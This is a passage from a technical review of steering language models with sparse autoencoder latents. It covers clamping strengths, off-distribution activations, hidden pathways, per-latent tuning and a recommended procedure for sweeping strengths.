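| Gemma-2-2B | Negative | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Positive | 0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Negative | 20.8% | 0% |

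The two Gemma rows are the clearest evidence that distance is not the whole explanation. Reversing the push hardly changed the geometry (length ratios of 1.29 and 1.24, cosines of 0.81 and 0.79), but the number of flagged answers fell from 21 of 36 to one of 36. In the positive direction, Gemma's answers kept returning to the latents' subject, as in a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup".

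In Llama, a positive push with three latents produced no flagged answers but reduced the diversity ratio to 0.42, compared with 0.94 for random directions. The detector again missed repeated phrases.

It is less clear whether combining latents matters. In Llama, a negative push with one latent did about as much damage as a push of the same length with three. With one latent, 12.5 per cent of answers were flagged, though the sample was small, and the diversity ratio was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for three. The researchers didn't test a single latent at the matched length in Gemma.

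Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude from the Qwen results that the model can do without any one of the three latents but needs some of them to write sentences with content. This is hard to accept given the strengths used. The average activation of #29108 is only about 12 higher in philosophical answers than in practical ones, so a push of −500 on a recipe goes far beyond removing the latent's contribution. Clamping all three latents to zero would test the claim more fairly.

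### Activations built from latents

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tests whether a model responds to an arbitrary combination of latents as it does to a normal activation. The researchers took the values of the active latents in a real activation and assigned them to a different set of latents. In one version, each replacement latent was active about as often as the original. In a more structured version, they also matched how closely each latent's direction aligned with that of the most active latent.

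They then moved the original activation towards each new combination in steps of 0.5 and recorded the step at which the model's final layer changed fastest. For comparison, they used real and random activations as targets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the table is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 0 means the results had the same distribution as those for real targets.

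| Target | Average step of fastest change | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Latents matched for frequency and alignment | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Latents matched for frequency only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

A combination therefore resembles a real activation more closely when its latents have natural relationships to one another. Part of this advantage arose because the targets matched only for frequency were farther from the starting points, and the advantage shrank when the researchers scaled the steps to the distance.

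Even the structured combinations were not fully normal, since the plateaus around them were weaker than those around real activations. Activations matched only for frequency had the steepest surroundings.

These experiments replaced every latent, whereas a clamp changes only one. When a latent is clamped to 1 times its maximum activation, most of the original structure survives. At 10 times, the clamped latent is probably the most active by far, while the other latents are active because the text is about something else. If their alignment with the most active latent matters as much as it seemed to in GPT-2, a strong clamp would disrupt that alignment on every token.

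### Bringing steered activations back to normal

If leaving the natural distribution damages the text, returning the vector to that distribution should repair some of the damage. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use to turn noise into pictures. They trained the model on a billion residual stream vectors from ordinary web text. To correct a steered vector, they mixed it half and half with noise, then used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps.

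In a test that steered Llama 8B with 500 randomly chosen latents at a range of strengths, a language model scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the latent's description. At a similar level of fluency, the text matched the description better with the correction than without it. For example, steering with one latent for scientific testing methods produced "the determination of the method for the determination of the method" without the correction, and a grammatical sentence about an association for official testing methods with it.

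This is good evidence that being off-distribution causes some of the failures. Luo and colleagues compared the methods at many strengths, including weak ones, so the result can't be explained by the correction simply weakening the push. But the experiment doesn't show which kinds of departure from the normal distribution matter, because the diffusion model can change the vector's length and direction, and perhaps also restore some of the latents that are normally active alongside the clamped one. The diffusion model also processes each token separately, so it can't detect that a latent is active on implausibly many tokens in a row.

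The same paper shows that an autoencoder's reconstructions are themselves off-distribution. In Llama 8B, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors, was 2.60 between two samples of real activations and 6.91 between real activations and reconstructions. Grant and colleagues also found that reconstructions in Llama 3 8B differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other. Anthropic's clamping procedure avoids this problem because it adds the reconstruction error back.

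### The expected answer by an unnatural route

Grant and colleagues point out that moving an activation off-distribution is harmless if it moves along a direction that doesn't affect later layers. They are more concerned about hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention. A hidden pathway can produce the expected answer and so seem to confirm a researcher's theory.

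They illustrate this with a small network that chooses class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. One of those units computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. This unit outputs zero on all four inputs.

Now suppose a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B input. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit that was always inactive now has a value of 0.5, while the other two are zero. The network switches to class A, as the researcher expected, but only through a unit it never uses on natural inputs, even though the change was no larger than the natural difference between the classes.

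Hidden pathways can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same push produces class A in one context and an unrelated third class in another. Tests on a few prompts could easily miss such effects.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can reveal such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, and confirmed that the pathways were inactive on all their normal prompts. They then altered the models' activations to produce the other answer on two tasks, choosing a singular or plural verb and choosing "he" or "she". They switched the planted pathways off to find out which successes depended on them.

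Each detection method's score is the chance that it ranks a success through a planted pathway above a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.62. On the pronoun task, both scored below 0.5 in every model because successes through the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Activations can therefore be close to the natural distribution even when a model isn't using its normal mechanism.

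A better test restricted neurons in later layers to the values they take in natural runs, and measured how much of the answer's advantage disappeared. Its scores were between 0.82 and 1 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some cases, but none was reliable.

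Hidden pathways may be rare in practice. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did for one method on the verb task, but that method was designed to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. Their check could also miss unnatural combinations of activations, and none of their interventions clamped a sparse autoencoder latent.

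### Ordinary activations and extreme clamps

An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration shows little about what the latent does at ordinary activations. It estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that the label fits less than 10 per cent of the latent's activations, all of them very strong. Anthropic's own scoring rated a typical text that activates the latent as irrelevant to the bridge. Clamping the latent at 10 times its maximum, rather than at a tenth of it, does not show what the more common weak activations do.

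According to the critique, extreme clamps can be useful for steering, but its objection applies to uses that depend on natural activations, such as shutting down an AI system whenever its latent for code errors becomes active. If the latent also responds weakly to many other things, the system would be shut down too often. Raising the activation threshold for a shutdown would mean missing some real errors.

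Templeton and colleagues themselves reported that the latent's weak activations were less specific than its strong ones. They had another Claude model rate how well the text matched the label for about 1,000 activations, and only the strong ones matched consistently. They suggest that activation strength might represent the model's confidence, that the latent might respond weakly to related landmarks, or that the autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly. They also argue that the largest activations affect behaviour most and that very weak ones probably mean little, since setting them to zero can make a latent more specific without making reconstruction much worse.

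A commenter on the critique agrees that researchers shouldn't interpret a latent only by its maximum activation, but notes that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The commenter proposes weighting each activation by its value. For example, if a tenth of a latent's activations concern the bridge and are ten times as strong as the rest, they make up 53 per cent of the weighted total.

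In the same reply, the commenter concedes that weak activations matter when latents work together. Several weakly active latents could jointly represent deception or a code error, even if none of their labels mentions it. As evidence against this, the commenter cites Anthropic's experiment, saying that removing the code error latent made Claude ignore a bug. But Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum rather than just removing it, so their experiment is open to the same objection as the bridge experiment.

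The best argument for the demonstrations is that Templeton and colleagues named the latents before clamping them, and the model's behaviour then fitted the names. Random damage would be very unlikely to make Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the result is good evidence that a large push along this latent's direction steers Claude's output towards the bridge.

The effect of a large clamp on a landmark's latent is much weaker evidence about the latent's role when it is only slightly active on a text about another landmark. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, small pushes were a poor guide to large ones, and there is no reason to expect large pushes to be a better guide to small ones. A more relevant test would set the latent to zero on texts that activate it weakly and measure how the model's predictions change. Even then, related latents would remain active without it, and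 the model may never produce that combination by itself.

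## Choosing a strength for a particular latent and prompt

No single clamping strength suits every latent, or even every prompt for the same latent. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, a coefficient of 8 changed the model's answer to "Who are you?", but changing its response to a request for business ideas required 11. At 11, the answer to "Who are you?" became gibberish. Researchers can partly predict which latents need a high strength, and they have tried lowering the strength as the model writes, but they still have to test several strengths on many prompts.

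### Why prompts need different strengths

Part of the difference may come from how likely the concept was before steering. The tower fits more easily into an answer to "Who are you?", which calls for a description, than into a list of business ideas. By the softmax formula, if a word that starts at one in 1,000 reaches a 50 per cent probability at a coefficient of 8, a word that starts at about one in 13,000 reaches it at 11.

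This doesn't explain why "Who are you?" also led to gibberish at a lower strength. Feedback might explain it, because a loop can start earlier when the answer is about the tower from its first sentence. If so, prompts that invite the concept would have both a lower threshold and a lower breakdown point.

The evidence for these two prompts is limited because it consists of individual answers from Neuronpedia's web interface. The model samples its tokens, so a second try might give a different answer. Scores in the larger sweep also varied widely at each coefficient, but we would need several answers to each prompt to separate the prompt's effect from chance.

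### Crowded latents need less steering

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether an autoencoder's weights alone can show how strongly a latent must be pushed. For each latent, they averaged the 50 highest cosine similarities between its decoder direction and all the others. A high average means that many other latents have similar directions. They then added the latent's direction at eight strengths and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 test requests by 10 percentage points.

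More crowded latents tended to need less steering. The table gives the rank correlation between how crowded a latent is and how much steering it needed, which would be −1 if a more crowded latent always needed less and 0 if there were no relationship. The correlation includes only the latents that reached the threshold.

| Model and layer | Latents in the autoencoder | Reached the threshold | Rank correlation |
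|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 88 of 100 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 89 of 100 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 73 of 100 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 73 of 75 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.22 |
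| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 98 of 113 | about 0 |

Crowding accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in the ranking in the best case, and less than 5 per cent in Llama. Khan and colleagues also used their measures to distinguish latents that needed a coefficient of 3 or less from those that needed more. Given one latent of each kind, the measures ranked the pair correctly 61 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model and layer.

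The measures were almost useless for predicting the coefficient itself, partly because the researchers tested so few values. With the smaller autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 100 latents reached the threshold at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, one reached it at 10, and 12 never did. Someone who started at 3 without knowing anything about crowding would have been close for most of them.

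Khan and colleagues attribute the relationship to overlap between decoder directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 4 along the other. Steering a crowded latent therefore also pushes along some of its neighbours' directions, which helps if they promote the same behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of the others. However, the researchers calculated that direction from the latents they were studying, so if a latent's neighbours came from the same set, they would align with the average partly because they were included in it.

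This resembles the earlier suggestion that a clamp must be strong because related latents stay inactive. The Eiffel Tower experiment tested that idea more directly and gave it little support, since steering two or eight latents for the tower, with their strengths tuned together, was only marginally better than steering one. Crowding could also be a disadvantage for other concepts if the neighbours promote unwanted subjects. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and did not measure side effects.

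Their results also show why a list of strengths doesn't transfer between layers. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard as at layer 22, and much of the text broke down. In Qwen, the latents that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, the opposite of what one would expect from the Gemma results.

### Tuning each latent and choosing better ones

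Jørgensen and Hansen chose a clamp value for each latent of Gemma-2-9B by trying 20 values, from 100 to 575, on the same 20 instructions, which took 400 answers per latent. They chose the value with the best average score on 15 of the instructions and scored it on the other five, then repeated this with different splits.

Scoring on separate instructions matters because the highest of 20 noisy averages is usually too high by chance. If all 20 clamp values were equally good and the score varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest of 20 independent averages would be about 0.25 above the true value. A hard instruction lowers all the averages, so using the same instructions at every clamp value reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

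On several topics, the tuned latents scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning each latent separately as an improvement on AXBENCH, which they say used one strength for all latents. But in AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues also chose a factor for each concept, so a shared setting cannot explain its low scores.

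AXBENCH's tuning was less precise, since Wu and colleagues chose each factor using only five answers per setting. But when Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to AXBENCH's. They probably tuned these latents the same way as their others. If so, more careful tuning contributed little, and most of the gain came from which latents they steered and how they labelled them.

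They found their latents by matching activations to the tags that users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. These latents did better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so better labels explain only part of the improvement. The new labels also improved the scores for prompting, which suggests that some of the new concepts were easier.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, isolated the effect of selection by tuning the factor for each latent throughout. They first listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the model's output matrix. They then steered the latent strongly on the prompt "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens. The latent's output score is the amount by which steering raises

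(1 − r/V) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. For a token near the top of the ranking, this is roughly the rise in its probability.

A latent for hair had an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a high strength it wrote "hair hair hair". A latent that is active on the word "primary" had an output score of almost zero. It had no visible effect at low or medium strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". More tuning would not have helped, because the latent had little effect until the text broke down.

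The table shows overall scores on AXBENCH's concepts for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The second and third rows give the most reliable comparison. Selection raised the score by 0.25 at layer 20 and by 0.08 at layer 31, by removing latents that steer badly at every factor. The other rows are harder to compare because Arad and colleagues used a different judge and different instructions. They also averaged each criterion over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can only raise the overall score.

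Latents selected for high output scores still need their strength tuned individually. Three of the example latents with high scores worked best at factors of 1.6, 4 and 6, where a factor of 1 is the largest activation of any latent on the prompt. For three others with output scores of zero, the best factor was listed as 0.2, the lowest on the list, because a stronger clamp doesn't help a latent that never produces its concept.

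The judge can also distort the choice of strength. When Jørgensen and Hansen clamped a latent for Spain, the model wrote a comment in Spanish in some code, and the judge gave the output 0 for the concept. If a judge misses indirect references like this, tuning may favour higher strengths that produce cruder mentions.

### Cheaper rules for setting the strength

Some researchers use a fixed strength instead of a full sweep. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) used a coefficient of 5 to steer up to 300 latents per autoencoder, with three prompts for each. This is a quick way to compare autoencoders, but a failure could mean either that the latent is ineffective or that 5 is the wrong strength for it.

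Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, started each latent at a high strength and lowered it until the model stopped repeating itself. This finds a strength close to the top of the useful range without needing a judge to choose it. They used the method to steer two reasoning models towards habits such as backtracking or checking an answer another way. Judges found the intended habit clearer in the steered text than in the unsteered text in 76 per cent of tests on competition mathematics and 87 per cent of tests on science questions. The method can still choose too high a strength, because a model can stop repeating itself and still write nonsense.

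Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, set a separate scale for each vector so that the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 0.5. A rise of that size cuts the probability that the model gives to a typical correct token to about 61 per cent of its original value. Directions to which the model is more sensitive therefore get a smaller scale. The rule makes the overall damage equal across latents, but some latents will still express their concept much more clearly than others.

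### Strength that falls as the model writes

A model may need a strong push to start on a subject and a much weaker one to stay on it. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, lowered the coefficient with every token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

Here α is the starting coefficient, t is the number of tokens generated so far, and ω and k control the decay. With α = 600, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the coefficients for the first five tokens are 600, 119, 38, 15 and 7. By the ninth token the coefficient is below 1.

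With a constant clamping strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B wrote "Since Since Since". A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy on mathematics problems but did worse than the decaying strength. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems for which the correct number appeared somewhere in the output.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| One latent, decaying strength | 18.9 | 52.2 |
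| One word added to the prompt | 18.4 ("Since") | 51.6 ("to") |
| Difference between average activations | 13.0 | 58.7 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3 | 69.7 |

Steering more than doubled accuracy in both models, but adding one word to the prompt did almost as well. We would expect this because the steering decays, so it pushes strongly on only the first few tokens. It seems to determine how the answer begins, and the model continues from there. That avoids the loop, but these results give little reason to prefer steering to adding the word.

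A rapid decay suits behaviour that continues by itself once it has started. For rules that apply to the whole answer, Xie kept the coefficient constant at 200. One latent made Gemma-2-9B write in capitals in 82 per cent of tests, while asking for capitals in the prompt worked in 70 per cent. For answers in JSON, a structured data format, the best latent worked in only 44 per cent of tests, while a difference between average activations worked in 98 per cent. These experiments did not test whether a decaying clamp would keep a model writing about a concept such as the Eiffel Tower.

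### Temperature and repetition penalty

The useful range also depends on how the model chooses tokens. The Eiffel Tower sweep used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A later version used a temperature of 0.5 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which improved fluency and reduced repetition without reducing references to the tower. Both settings changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

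A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the softmax, which favours tokens that are already likely. If a word about the concept has a probability of 10 per cent and one other word has the remaining 90, the concept's word falls to 1.2 per cent. Lowering the temperature can therefore raise the clamping strength needed for a visible effect. Once the concept's word is the more likely of the two, the lower temperature makes it even more likely and could encourage a loop.

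The repetition penalty counters the loop by dividing the positive logits of tokens already in the text by 1.1 and multiplying negative ones by 1.1. A logit of 20 becomes 18.2, which cuts the token's odds to about a sixth of what they were. The penalty can keep a model coherent under stronger steering, but it can also cause a check for repeated words alone to miss breakdown. It therefore makes sense to choose the strength under the settings the model will use afterwards.

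### Vectors that target a latent's effects

Changing the steering direction may help more than adjusting the strength. Chalnev and colleagues found a latent that is active on months in dates such as "1st of January", but steering with it made Gemma-2-2B write the digits of years.

Their method, SAE-targeted steering, builds a direction from measured effects:

1. Steer the model with each of 50,000 decoder directions from a larger autoencoder, using the loss rule to set the scale.
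2. Run the resulting text through the unsteered model and the smaller autoencoder, and record how much each latent's average activation has changed.
3. Fit a linear formula, ŷ = xM + b, that predicts these changes from the steering vector x.
4. To target latent j, take its column of M, scaled to length 1, and subtract the vector Mb, also scaled to length 1. Rescale the result to length 1.

The last subtraction is meant to remove side effects that steering in any direction tends to have. Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine subjects, multiplying a score for the subject by a score for coherence, each between 0 and 1. At the best scale for each subject, the product averaged 0.36 for targeted vectors in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.13 for the latents' own directions. In Gemma-2-9B the averages were 0.34 and 0.22.

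Chalnev and colleagues report that targeted vectors beat both alternatives on seven of the nine subjects over a wide range of scales, which suggests that more settings give acceptable text. But a higher peak does not by itself mean a wider useful range, and Chalnev and colleagues did not measure the range's width. The range also still has an upper limit. For London, the best scale was 100, and at 160 the text was almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

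The coherence score also rose from 0.64 to 0.71 before falling. Steering with only the subtracted part had the same effect and filled the text with proper nouns, so the judge may have scored the text higher for names rather than for better writing. The tests used 32-token continuations of "I think" and "Surprisingly,", so they don't show whether one scale would work for requests as different as "Who are you?" and a list of business ideas.

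### How to run a sweep

These results suggest a procedure for choosing a strength:

1. Measure the residual norm at the layer where the clamp will act, on both prompts and generated text. Check whether the first token has a much larger norm than the rest.

2. Start with pushes between about 0.1 and 1 times the norm, in both directions, then add values wherever the text begins to change. A coarse list can miss the useful range. Negative values can reveal behaviour that the label doesn't suggest, such as the "we" voice that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found in Gemma.

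3. Include the unsteered model and, when clamping, a clamp value of zero, which is a different condition.

4. Repeat the test with an unrelated latent or a random direction at the same strength. If the result is similar, the size of the push may explain it better than the latent's meaning.

5. Use many kinds of prompt and collect several answers to each, at the length and decoding settings of the intended use. With a standard deviation of 0.6, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two strengths takes about 140 independent answers at each. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 565. Using the same prompts at every strength can reduce these numbers.

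6. Score the concept and coherence separately, and read some of the answers at every strength, since automatic checks can miss broken text.

7. Choose a value well inside the range where both scores are acceptable, since the single highest score may be luck. Then test it on prompts that played no part in the choice, and record how many answers lack the concept and how many are incoherent. If both kinds of failure are common, raising the strength will worsen one and lowering it will worsen the other, so a different latent or a separate strength for each kind of prompt is more likely to help.
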